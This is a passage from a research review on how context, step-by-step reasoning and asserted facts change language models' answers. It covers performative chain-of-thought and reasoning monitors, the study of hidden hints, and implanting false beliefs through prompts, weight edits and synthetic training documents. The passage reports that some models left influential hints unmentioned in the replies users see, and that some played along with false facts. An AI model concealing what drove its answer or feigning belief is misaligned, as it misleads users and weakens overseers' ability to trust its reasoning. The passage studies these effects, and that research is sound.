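The emphasis in those prompts was at least about the task. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, came closer to testing for spillover by adding text unrelated to the questions. They put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements on economic and social matters. Six of the articles were about everyday objects, such as a table or a cup, six about kinds of music, and six about US presidents. The paragraph was at the start of the user's message, not in a system prompt.

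The models replied in free text, and another model converted each reply into a degree of agreement. On a sample of 200 replies, its ratings matched a human reader's 91% of the time. The test then gives a score from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). D'Avenia and Basile used ten question formats and four ways of pressing the model for a clear opinion, which gave 40 pairs of scores for each paragraph.

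In the main model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, the paragraph about Donald Trump moved the economic score 5.25 points to the right, and in some replies the model imitated Trump's way of talking. The paragraph about tables also moved the score to the right, by 1.19 points, and those about bottles, cups and plates moved it by about 1 point. The sink and chair paragraphs had smaller effects that were not significant. For scale, the test's website placed Trump and Hillary Clinton about 1 point apart on the economic axis in 2016.

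A description of a table seems unlikely to make anything explicit about taxes. The effect may come from a change in how emphatically the model answers. If its answers began on the left, any paragraph that made them milder would move the score to the right, even if the model still took the same side on every statement. Added text alone can't explain the effect, though, because the paragraphs about jazz, reggae and hip-hop left the average economic score almost unchanged. Either the subject of the paragraph matters, or those three kinds of music have associations that happened to cancel the general shift.

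Some of the replies suggest a different cause, that the model may start to speak as whatever it has just read about and pick up opinions as a result. It sometimes drew an analogy between the object and the political question, and in one reply it introduced itself as a sink. It is unclear, though, what political opinions a model would pick up from furniture.

The effect may not be general. The objects had little influence on Mistral-7B, whether or not its refusals were removed. Removing the refusals also changed the Llama model in other ways. When the original took a position, the altered version took the same side only 84% of the time. The original also moved to the right, and further than the altered version, but it gave no clear position in about 35% of its replies, so its scores are less reliable. A single paragraph represented each object, so the results describe those paragraphs better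 than they describe tables or cups in general. A furniture shop that pastes product descriptions into its chatbot's context still has good reason to test the chatbot's political answers before launch.

A deliberate search can find other unrelated instructions with much larger effects. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find system prompts that never mention the task but make models favour the first answer option or choose wrong answers, sometimes more effectively than a direct instruction to do so. Because the search selected the most effective prompts it could find, the result is little evidence of how often ordinary prompts have such effects.

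## Experiments on step-by-step reasoning

A model's written reasoning might change its answer, or it might only set out an answer the model would have given anyway. To find out which, researchers have switched the reasoning off, stopped it partway, or replaced it with reasoning from another source.

### Thinking on and off

Madur compared five models on 100 moral scenarios. Each model gave a verdict and chose the ethical framework behind it from six labels, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological" (based on duties). The table shows the share of scenarios on which the majority answer out of three changed when Madur switched reasoning on.

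| Model | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In all five models, the framework changed more often than the verdict, but it also varied more between repeated runs. Within a single setting, the three answers differed in framework on 4 to 22 scenarios and in verdict on at most 7.

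Some arithmetic shows how many changes chance alone could produce. Suppose a model gives a certain verdict with probability $p$ on every run, with or without reasoning. Three answers disagree with probability $3p(1-p)$. The majority gives that verdict with probability $m = p^2(3-2p)$, so two majorities differ with probability $2m(1-m)$. The ratio

$$\frac{2m(1-m)}{3p(1-p)}$$

is highest when $p$ is 0.5, where it is two-thirds, and falls to 0.2 when $p$ is 0.9. If a model's answers disagree on seven scenarios, chance should therefore change about five majority verdicts when all seven are close calls, and only one or two when the model leans strongly one way. For 22 scenarios with two competing labels each, chance could change up to about 15 frameworks. Much of the change in frameworks may well be noise. The eight or nine changed verdicts in DeepSeek and Qwen are harder to explain that way.

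Even those changes may reflect small shifts, because Madur ran DeepSeek and Qwen at a temperature of zero, where a slight shift can reverse a model's answer.

The models also did very different amounts of reasoning. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so its 1% result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with 84 tokens and Gemini changed one with 532. Madur also wrote the scenarios without outside checks, and many are versions of famous thought experiments. The usual answers are probably in the models' training data, which would keep their verdicts stable.

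With reasoning on, the five models agreed more on the 21 scenarios that had divided them, but they split four to one on four of the 79 where they had been unanimous. Noise would produce some of both effects, because Madur sorted the scenarios by the models' answers without reasoning. Measuring again, with or without reasoning, would tend to make the most divided scenarios look less divided and the unanimous ones less unanimous.

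Three of the models gave more consistent verdicts with reasoning. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. If a model already endorses the principle that nationality is irrelevant, then reasoning that makes its verdicts match brings out a consequence of that principle that it had missed. But the counts are tiny, and Madur didn't ask the models about the principle.

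Questions that build on one another show more clearly where reasoning has an effect. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant, one of whom has a history of unhealthy behaviour, such as heavy drinking. They asked 12 models whether this patient was responsible for the behaviour, for the disease and for missing out on the treatment, and which patient should get it. Seven of the models answered both with and without reasoning.

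The models held the patient about equally responsible for the behaviour with or without reasoning. The reasoning versions held the patient more responsible for the disease and the missed transplant, although part of that gap may arise because five models appear in only one of the two groups. Reasoning did not make the models more willing to give the kidney to the other patient, a decision people usually base on these judgments of responsibility. If anything, the models moved further towards choosing at random.

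More reasoning doesn't always change a model's answers. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, told models to focus on reasons for or against a user's stated belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano gave the answer the instruction favoured 59% to 84% of the time, even though some questions were about gravity and DNA. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high made almost no difference. Since the models reasoned at both settings, this doesn't show what they would have answered without reasoning.

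### When the model settles on an answer

Comparing answers with reasoning on and off doesn't show when an answer changed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. They used three methods:

- **Forced answering** cuts the reasoning off at some point and makes the model choose an option immediately.
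- **A probe** predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations up to that point.
- **A monitor**, which is another language model, reads the text so far and reports whether it indicates an answer.

A linear probe that used one token at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers trained another that combines the activations of all the tokens so far.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well from the beginning, but the monitor couldn't find that answer in the text until later. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 replies, the probe's confidence in the final answer never fell below 90%. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues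 call such reasoning "performative".

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually, so the reasoning did not start from a settled answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the rates differed more, but only about half as much as on MMLU-Redux.

A question's difficulty depends on the model. The smallest relative of DeepSeek-R1 in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance even on MMLU-Redux. Some visible changes of mind seem to be real, since steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation were about twice as common in replies where the probe wasn't confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues could not reliably match individual steps of this kind to jumps in the probe's confidence.

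*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which was forced to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Across multiple-choice, numerical, search and tool-selection tasks, its answer changed at some point in 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote 760 more tokens on average. The title describes the other two-thirds of cases well, but a third is a lot if the question is whether reasoning alters answers. The rate also varied widely between tasks. The answer almost never changed on tool selection, while it changed at least once on about half of the multiple-choice questions.

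A model's answer can change during a run even if the model endorses the claim just as often overall. Suppose a model endorses a claim in 60 of 100 runs without reasoning. When it is forced to answer at the start of a run, its most probable answer is always "true". If 40 of 100 runs with reasoning end in "false", a researcher who compares the first and last answers in each run will count 40 changes. The question was close and the reasoning led to different answers in different runs, but the endorsement rate is still 60%. To detect a change in endorsement, researchers need to compare many complete runs of the same question with and without reasoning.

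Forced answers are more useful here than probes because they are actual answers, and a forced answer before any reasoning is close to the baseline. However, stopping a model midway through its reasoning puts it in a situation it rarely encountered in training. Probes avoid this interruption, but it is less certain what they detect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that reasoning text often names several candidate answers, and that just before a model writes one, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe could therefore detect the candidate the model is about to name, and this could be mistaken for a decision.

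They tested this on puzzles by training two probes at the same point, just before the model first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the candidate the model was about to name was right 97% of the time, against 23% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. The final answer was still undetectable sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but one token before, the probe identified it 86% of the time.

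Han and colleagues also report a case that supports *Reasoning Theater*, although the previous result seems to count against it. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, a probe covering all the text so far detected the final answer much better than it detected the next name. This setup closely resembles the one in which Boppana and colleagues found early answers. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't say which change reversed the result.

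Other models seem to decide late in their reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's reasoning to predict whether it would act or abstain, and scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a prediction from the text alone, then jumped to 0.98 at the end. The final score may be high simply because the model had already written down its decision.

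The best evidence that a model's decision can precede and shape its reasoning comes from an intervention. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activations along the direction that separated the two choices reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice. These experiments tested tool calls, so they don't show whether a model's view on a topic such as the minimum wage also forms before its reasoning.

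### Replacing the reasoning

Another approach is to give the model someone else's reasoning as if it were its own. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes such a test on 30 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and arguments for both written by human experts. The researchers first recorded which action each model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the same action or the other one.

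With an argument for the other action, the models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases. With an argument for the same action, they did so in 1% to 10%. The second comparison rules out the unfamiliar writing as the main cause. (The description of the method lists Qwen3-30B as the third model, but the results list GPT-5-mini, so one set of figures is hard to attribute.)

*MOREBENCH* takes this as a sign that the reasoning is probably faithful, meaning that it reflects what produces the answer. The result shows that text in the reasoning slot can control the choice, but not that the model's own reasoning changed its answer. A model could lean towards one action from the start, write reasoning to match, and still follow an opposing argument if a researcher inserted one.

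The models might also have followed the stated conclusion and ignored the argument. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found this problem in studies that corrupt parts of a worked solution to see which parts matter. Corrupting the last third of solutions to school maths problems cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. The same corruption cut accuracy by only 4 points when Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, so most of the original drop had come from that line.

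Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. The largest models in the *MOREBENCH* test are bigger than any of these, so they might not adopt a conclusion just because it is stated. But a model can't check a moral recommendation against the reasoning for it the way it can check a sum against its working. Repeating the swap without the sentences that state a conclusion would show how much of the change comes from the arguments.

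Early research on faithfulness used simpler tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints in a prompt could change models' answers without the models mentioning those hints in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or corrupted it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the task and the size of the model. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Yüksel and colleagues in which 12 reasoning models acknowledged influential hints 87.5% of the time in their thinking text, but only 28.6% of the time in the replies that users see.

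### Opposite answers from similar reasoning

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment examines what happens to a model's reasoning when its answer changes. Eight models answered questions about 200 facts, half well known and half obscure, with a document in the context that gave a wrong answer. In one version, the model first answered unaided, and the user then wrote "I found a source that says" and gave the wrong answer. In another, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

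For obscure facts, a model sometimes accepted the document's answer in the first version and rejected it in the second. Jeripity Venkata found 71 such pairs, about a fifth of those compared. The two pieces of reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.78, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

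In one pair, the question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the document described him as a politician. In both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In the first, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, then accepted the document's claim. In the second, it wrote that the claim didn't match what it knew.

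The facts in the text were therefore compatible with either answer, and a reader could not have predicted the model's answer from them alone. The prompt had changed how much weight the model gave to the document.

The similarity score probably exaggerates how alike the texts are. Before comparing them, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which would show which source a model trusted. The score also depends heavily on topic, so two texts about the same astronomer will score as similar even if one contains a crucial "not". GPT-4o was an exception, because its reasoning clearly changed with its answer. It gave specific details when it accepted the document and said it didn't know when it rejected the document.

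The models' own confidence ratings were a little more informative. For obscure facts, a model gave slightly higher ratings when it had known the fact before seeing the document, but this explained only about 2% of the variation.

### Telling three outcomes apart

Step-by-step reasoning can display an answer the model had already reached, draw a consequence it had not yet drawn, or change the answer without support from anything the model endorsed before. Only the first two fit the making-explicit description. No single measurement distinguishes all three, but two together can mostly distinguish them.

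| What the reasoning does | Endorsement with and without reasoning | Premises and steps, each tested alone at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Displays a settled answer | Same, within noise | No need to test |
| Draws a missed consequence | Different | The model accepts them all |
| Moves the answer without support | Different | The model rejects at least one |

The first measurement compares what the model endorses with and without step-by-step reasoning, using a rerun to estimate noise. Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning can then show where a change occurred. The second measurement applies the consequence version of the standard to the reasoning text. The tester lists the premises and steps in that text and asks the model whether it endorses each one, in a fresh context and without reasoning.

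The kidney case shows how this could work, with invented figures. Suppose a model endorses "the patient is responsible for the disease" in 50 of 100 runs without reasoning and 85 with it. The reasoning relies on three premises, which the model endorses at baseline at these rates:

- The patient is responsible for drinking heavily: 98 runs.
- The disease was a foreseeable result of the drinking: 95 runs.
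- People are responsible for the foreseeable results of whatever they are responsible for: 90 runs.

The model can fail to endorse one or more of these premises in at most $2 + 5 + 10 = 17$ runs in 100, so if it always drew the inference, it would endorse the conclusion in at least 83. A rise from 50 to 85 then looks like the model drawing a consequence it had missed. But if the model endorses the third premise in only 40 runs, always drawing the inference would guarantee only 33 endorsements of the conclusion. The rise would need other support, and if the tester can't find any in the text, it counts as an unsupported change.

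Hosseini and colleagues measured something close to the first premise and the conclusion, but not the principle connecting them. Their results therefore can't show whether reasoning revealed a commitment the model already had or created a new one.

An unsupported step can appear in otherwise sensible reasoning. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gives an example from a school maths test. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people and each bag costs $2, so she will spend $24. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, calculated that 12 people would come and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave nine bags and $18. It had applied the figure for invited guests to the guests who would come. If asked about that step alone, the model might well reject it. Such errors were uncommon. On 100 problems,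 telling the model to think step by step raised the number of correct answers from 88 to 93, although Khan ran each problem only once.

Testing the premises can miss the cause of the change, because the text may not contain it. The model might endorse every stated premise even though a hint elsewhere in the context caused the change, as in the experiments by Turpin and colleagues. One check is to put only the listed premises into a fresh context and ask for an immediate answer. If endorsement of the conclusion rises to about 85 runs, the premises are enough to produce the change. If it stays at 50, either something else caused the change or the model can't draw the inference without writing out the steps.

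### People who think aloud

Psychologists who ask people to report their thoughts face a similar problem, because the request might change the thinking. Ericsson and Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that the effect depends on what people have to report. Someone who just says their thoughts aloud while solving a puzzle should solve it as well as someone who stays silent, though perhaps more slowly. But someone who has to explain each move must come up with reasons they might not otherwise have thought of, which can change the solution.

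Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 meta-analysis, "Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?", used 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to test whether people perform differently when they verbalize their thinking. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03, but asking people to describe or explain their thinking changed it, usually for the better.

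Asking a model to think aloud can change how it reaches its answer, so its reasoning is not necessarily safe to read even when it doesn't have to explain itself. A person who stays silent still thinks, but a model with its reasoning switched off loses the intermediate steps and has only the computation behind the tokens of its answer. The instruction to think step by step therefore gives the model more working to do as well as a way to report it. Everything the model writes also becomes part of the input for its next token, whereas a person can say something and then pay no attention to it.

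The measures also differ. Most of the human studies counted correct solutions, but moral and political claims often have no agreed correct answer. An average effect near zero could also result from people changing their answers in opposite directions.

A closer parallel would be to compare written reasoning with the same number of meaningless filler tokens. Garcia notes that Pfau and colleagues have explored whether models can use such tokens for hidden computation. If a model changed its verdict after the reasoning but not after the filler, the extra computation alone probably wouldn't explain the change, and the tester could look for the cause in what the model had written.

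## Experiments that assert a claim and check the claims around it

If a prompt states a fact, some of the model's other answers should change and the rest should stay the same. A tester can therefore list the correct changes in advance, which nobody can do for an instruction like "Be concise". Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to replace particular facts a model has learned, have run tests this way for several years. Most of them alter the model's weights, but they often compare the result with the much simpler method of stating the new fact in the context.

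### Propagation and locality

The field relies on two scores, propagation and locality. Propagation, which many papers call portability, measures how often the model answers in line with the new fact when asked about claims that follow from it. Locality measures how often the model still answers correctly when asked about neighbouring facts that the edit gives no reason to change.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tests an edit that makes an invented politician, Marek Lepp, the head of state of Estonia. The direct question is who Estonia's head of state is, which a model can answer by copying if the new fact is in its context. For a propagation question, such as who is head of state of Toomas Hendrik Ilves's country, the model has to supply the fact that Ilves is Estonian before it can answer "Marek Lepp".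 A locality question might be which currency Estonia uses, and the answer should still be the euro.

Suppose a tester writes ten questions of each kind about Estonia, and the unedited model gets all ten locality questions right. After the edit, it gives the new name in eight of the propagation questions, so propagation is 80%, and gives the same correct answer as before to nine of the locality questions, so locality is 90%. Neither score means much alone, because a model that ignored the edit would have perfect locality, and one that answered "Marek Lepp" to every question about Estonia would have perfect propagation.

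Locality is a narrow test for spillover. Gao and colleagues used locality questions on topics such as geography, currency and history, and checked that the unedited models could answer nearly all of them. Facts that models answer this reliably are among the least likely to flip. The questions also don't cover topics like the minimum wage, so a high locality score can't rule out a change in associated claims. But a drop of a few points means that the edit disturbed answers that should have been very stable.

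### Stating the fact or editing the weights

Early editing research mostly checked whether a model could repeat the new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits that also checks the fact's consequences. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also infer that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The weight-editing methods tested did not consistently change such related answers. Stating the new fact in the context scored best on the benchmark.

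Gao and colleagues found a similar gap in a much newer model, Qwen3-32B. They used 38 plausible updates, such as new presidents and company heads, and 341 counterfactual ones, such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". The table gives percentages. The worked examples, taken from cases outside the test, show the model how to reason from a new fact. AlphaEdit edits the model's weights directly.

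| Condition | Propagation, plausible | Locality, plausible | Propagation, counterfactual | Locality, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 97.0 | – | 96.5 |
| Needed facts in context | 97.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Needed facts and worked examples in context | 92.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 86.4 |
| Retrieved facts and worked examples in context | 93.8 | 91.3 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 92.1 | 14.2 | 80.5 |

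AlphaEdit's figures are for answers given after step-by-step reasoning, which often undid the edit. Without reasoning, the edited model answered the direct question correctly for 96.5% of the plausible updates, but propagation was still only 4.3%.

Putting the needed facts in context lowered locality by 3.6 points on the plausible updates and 6.7 on the counterfactual ones. The starting score is never quite 100%. Unedited Llama 3.1 70B scored 97.1% on both sets, though Gao and colleagues tried facts in context only with Qwen. The plausible set has 559 locality questions and the counterfactual set about 341, so the drops are about 20 and 23 questions. These are 2.8 and 3.5 standard errors even if the conditions are treated as independent samples, but the 559 questions cluster around a few dozen subjects, so the 2.8 overstates the strength of the evidence for the first drop.

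Some of this loss may be reasonable. If the prompt says that the Chinese film director Zhang Yimou is a citizen of Ghana, a model could reasonably become less sure about where he grew up. A counterfactual claim conflicts with many other claims, and there is usually more than one way to make them consistent again. This may partly explain why locality fell further on the counterfactual set.

Adding the worked examples to the same facts lowered the score by another 2.8 points on one set and 3.4 on the other. This loss is harder to justify, because the examples contain no information about the subject of the question. Gao and colleagues describe such losses as interference from the context. The examples might also teach the model to override what it knows more freely, since they demonstrate doing so. Testing a placebo text of the same length would help to separate these explanations, and would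 show how much of the original 3.6 and 6.7 points came from adding any text.

### False facts in four grades

High propagation shows that a model uses the new fact, but not whether the model would stand by it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested both using 24 false facts, sorted by how plausible each would seem to the model. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date a model's training data ends.

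| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States never implemented the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |

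Each fact had a description several paragraphs long, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. This detail made the fact more believable and settled questions that a single sentence would leave open. For instance, if gravity follows a cube law, either the year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, and stating the law alone doesn't determine which.

The main experiments compared three ways of getting a fact into Llama 3.3 70B:

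- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that most often led the model to prefer the false description when it saw the true and false ones side by side.
- **Weight editing.** They split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to them.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, papers and textbook passages that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

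Picking the best of 20 prompts tests prompting under favorable conditions. Pasting the false description into the system prompt did worse, although it made the same claims. Some of that gap comes from selecting the best prompt, but the gap also suggests that persuasive wording has an effect beyond the claims it conveys.

### Using the fact several steps away

Three kinds of test measured whether a model applied the fact without being asked about it directly. One of the egregious facts was that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F. For a **downstream task**, the model wrote code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. For a question about **causal implications**, it described the heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs. For a **rough numerical estimate**, it worked out a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because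 hotter ovens wear out faster.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. In all three tests, the prompted models and the models trained on documents usually sided with the false fact unless it was egregious, while weight editing mostly failed to make models do so.

One prompted model went as far as building a false fact into its code. The false fact was that human traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, and that a fictitious Dr Elena Marconi had discovered this in 2018. The request was to repair a trading algorithm. It mentioned that traders cluster around certain percentage levels, but it didn't name Fibonacci or Marconi. The prompted model recommended reading about Marconi's findings, chose the Fibonacci percentages as the algorithm's parameters and wrote code around them. The weight-edited model did not use the false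 fact.

The judge left out ambiguous replies, which makes the results look better than they are. On direct questions about events after the cutoff, the unprompted model declined to answer about half the time, and the trained model about a fifth of the time. The scores for those events therefore cover only the questions each model answered. The unprompted model also already favoured many of the false versions of these events, because the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The middle two grades are a better test of the prompt's effect.

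### The same fact under challenge

Slocum and colleagues then pressured the models to give up the false facts. They instructed the models to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", asked them to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Models trained on documents mostly held on to all but the egregious facts. Prompted models gave up the false facts far more often.

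For example, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the prompt said that they had passed it by 52% to 48%, and the model repeated this when asked. When instructed to say what it believed, the model answered that voters had defeated the amendment. When told to criticise the false account, it added that 59% had voted against the amendment. This figure is correct and did not appear in the false account, so the model must have retained it from training.

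Argument alone had less effect in this case. Partway through, the prompted model insisted that the amendment "did indeed pass". After several rounds it apologised and called its story problematic, but it never gave the true result. The opponent had attacked the story's internal logic without saying what really happened. Directly inviting the model to set the story aside was much more effective at recovering the old answer.

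The comparison between prompting and training is also uneven. A prompted model has the false claim in its context, and an instruction to ignore what it was taught can override that text, but a trained model has no such text to override. Some of the difference may therefore reflect which instruction took priority rather than how firmly either model held the claim.

Even the trained models didn't treat the facts they were trained on as true in every context. A model trained on the cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on the answers to questions that depended on counterfactual facts. The model got 89.0% of the propagation questions right when it answered immediately, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one reply it recalled that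 Japan's official language was Swedish, added that it was really Japanese, and answered "Japanese". An earlier view can therefore survive both prompting and a change to the model's weights.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the difference in the models' internal activations. They trained a standard linear probe on 200 true and false statements about how to classify things such as airlines and plants, then applied it to statements of the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

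By this measure, most of the prompted facts and most of the facts from document training looked like genuine knowledge. The egregious ones again did worst. By contrast, Sturgeon and colleagues, who ran role-play experiments on the same Llama 3.3 70B, found that playing Darwin did not move Darwin's false beliefs into the region of true statements. A persuasive prompt and an instruction to play a character may work differently inside the model, although the two teams trained their probes on different statements.

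A second, stricter probe gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left 20 other subjects alone. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining subject. The probe identified the prompted falsehoods as false, along with most of those implanted by document training, but it missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

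The two results are compatible. The standard probe shows that prompted falsehoods fall on the true side of a line fitted to ordinary facts, while the stricter one shows that a different line separates them from genuine knowledge. That second line need not mark disbelief, because a claim the model has just read is probably represented differently from one it learned in training, whether or not the model believes it. The implanted true facts reduce this problem, since the stricter probe had to classify them as true despite their artificial origin. But Slocum and colleagues caution that telling two kinds of fact apart does not establish that the model disbelieves one of them.

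Asking the model to scrutinise its beliefs changed its internal signal as well as its answer. On the standard probe, prompted falsehoods then looked less like truths, and this drop was larger than for the trained models.

### Playing along, or answering by context

A prompt can thus change a model's answers to many entailed claims while its earlier view remains easy to elicit. One explanation is that the model still treats the claim as false but answers as if it were true because the prompt seems to call for that. The other is that endorsement depends on context, so the model has no single underlying verdict and each context produces its own. Both explanations allow that the prompt changed endorsement, but they lead to different predictions.

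| Test | If the model plays along | If endorsement depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer would harm someone | The old answer returns | The asserted answer mostly stays, since harm is no evidence against it |
| The model faces equally strong pressure against a claim it endorses at baseline | It defends that claim much better than the asserted one | It gives way about as easily |
| A probe reads the claim while the model gives the asserted answer | The claim registers as false | The claim registers as true until the context changes |

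The first test comes closest to detecting when a model is only pretending to believe something. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a LessWrong post, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one role-playing the belief. It suggests using harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play, but calls this only a slight improvement.

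Slocum and colleagues ran a version of that test. They told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It pretended convincingly on ordinary questions, but returned to the truth much more often than the document-trained model when a false answer would have caused real harm, so the test can evidently expose pretending. Putting the 20 persuasive prompts through the same scenarios would show whether they also lead the model only to pretend. The persuaded model already resembles the openly pretending one in one respect, because both did badly when told to scrutinise their reasoning.

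The evidence on the second test is mixed. The untrained model often adopted the false description when a simulated web search returned it, despite having learned otherwise, and the document-trained models often gave up their false facts when the search returned the true description. The two effects were of similar size for most grades of fact, which fits the context reading well. Of the ways the researchers presented the same description, the system prompt had the weakest effect and the search result had the strongest. But the characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' study gave up their false beliefs under a mild challenge far more readily than their true ones, which looks more like playing along.

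The probe results are split between the two readings in the same way. The standard probe's result fits the context reading, because prompted falsehoods registered as true at first and as less true under scrutiny. The stricter probe's result is compatible with the first reading, which requires that the falsehoods stay marked as false.

Sometimes a model's reasoning text directly supports the first reading. Gao and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that an invented woman, Cassandra Vane, was head of New York City's government and that this superseded its prior knowledge. In its reasoning, the model wrote "That's probably a fictional scenario", named the real mayor, and then used Vane anyway because the user had said to. It then muddled the question and answered with her birthplace. When told that Martin Luther King Jr. was a citizen of Vietnam, the model noted that this conflicted with its prior knowledge,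 but still correctly worked out that the capital of his country would be Hanoi. That answer counts as successful propagation.

These doubts affected what a copy of the model learned when Gao and colleagues trained it on such reasoning. Asked about the plausible updates without being given them, the copy answered only 10.5% of the direct questions correctly if the original model had seen bare facts, but all of them if the original had seen the same facts as news stories. The researchers think the bare facts taught the copy to treat each update as a temporary input. In one of the story cases, about a new prime minister of Japan, the original model's reasoning had found no conflict and accepted the report.

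The two readings may both be right, for different claims. A model that reads a believable report about something that changes often, such as who holds an office, has good reason to accept it. A claim that contradicts much of what the model learned is easier to treat as a supposition. But the context reading can explain almost any result, since every new test is also a new context. It is informative only if we specify in advance which contexts should change an answer and by how much.

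The view that prompts only make things explicit is easier to defend if the model is playing along. Someone who supposes that cakes bake at 450°F and concludes that bakery ovens wear out sooner is using a conditional they already accepted. The easy recovery of earlier answers therefore doesn't count against that view, but the loss of locality does, at least where the lost answers had no connection with the supplied fact. Whether the model is playing along makes no difference to someone who asks the chatbot how hot to set the oven, because the reply is 450°F either way.

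### Beliefs about the self

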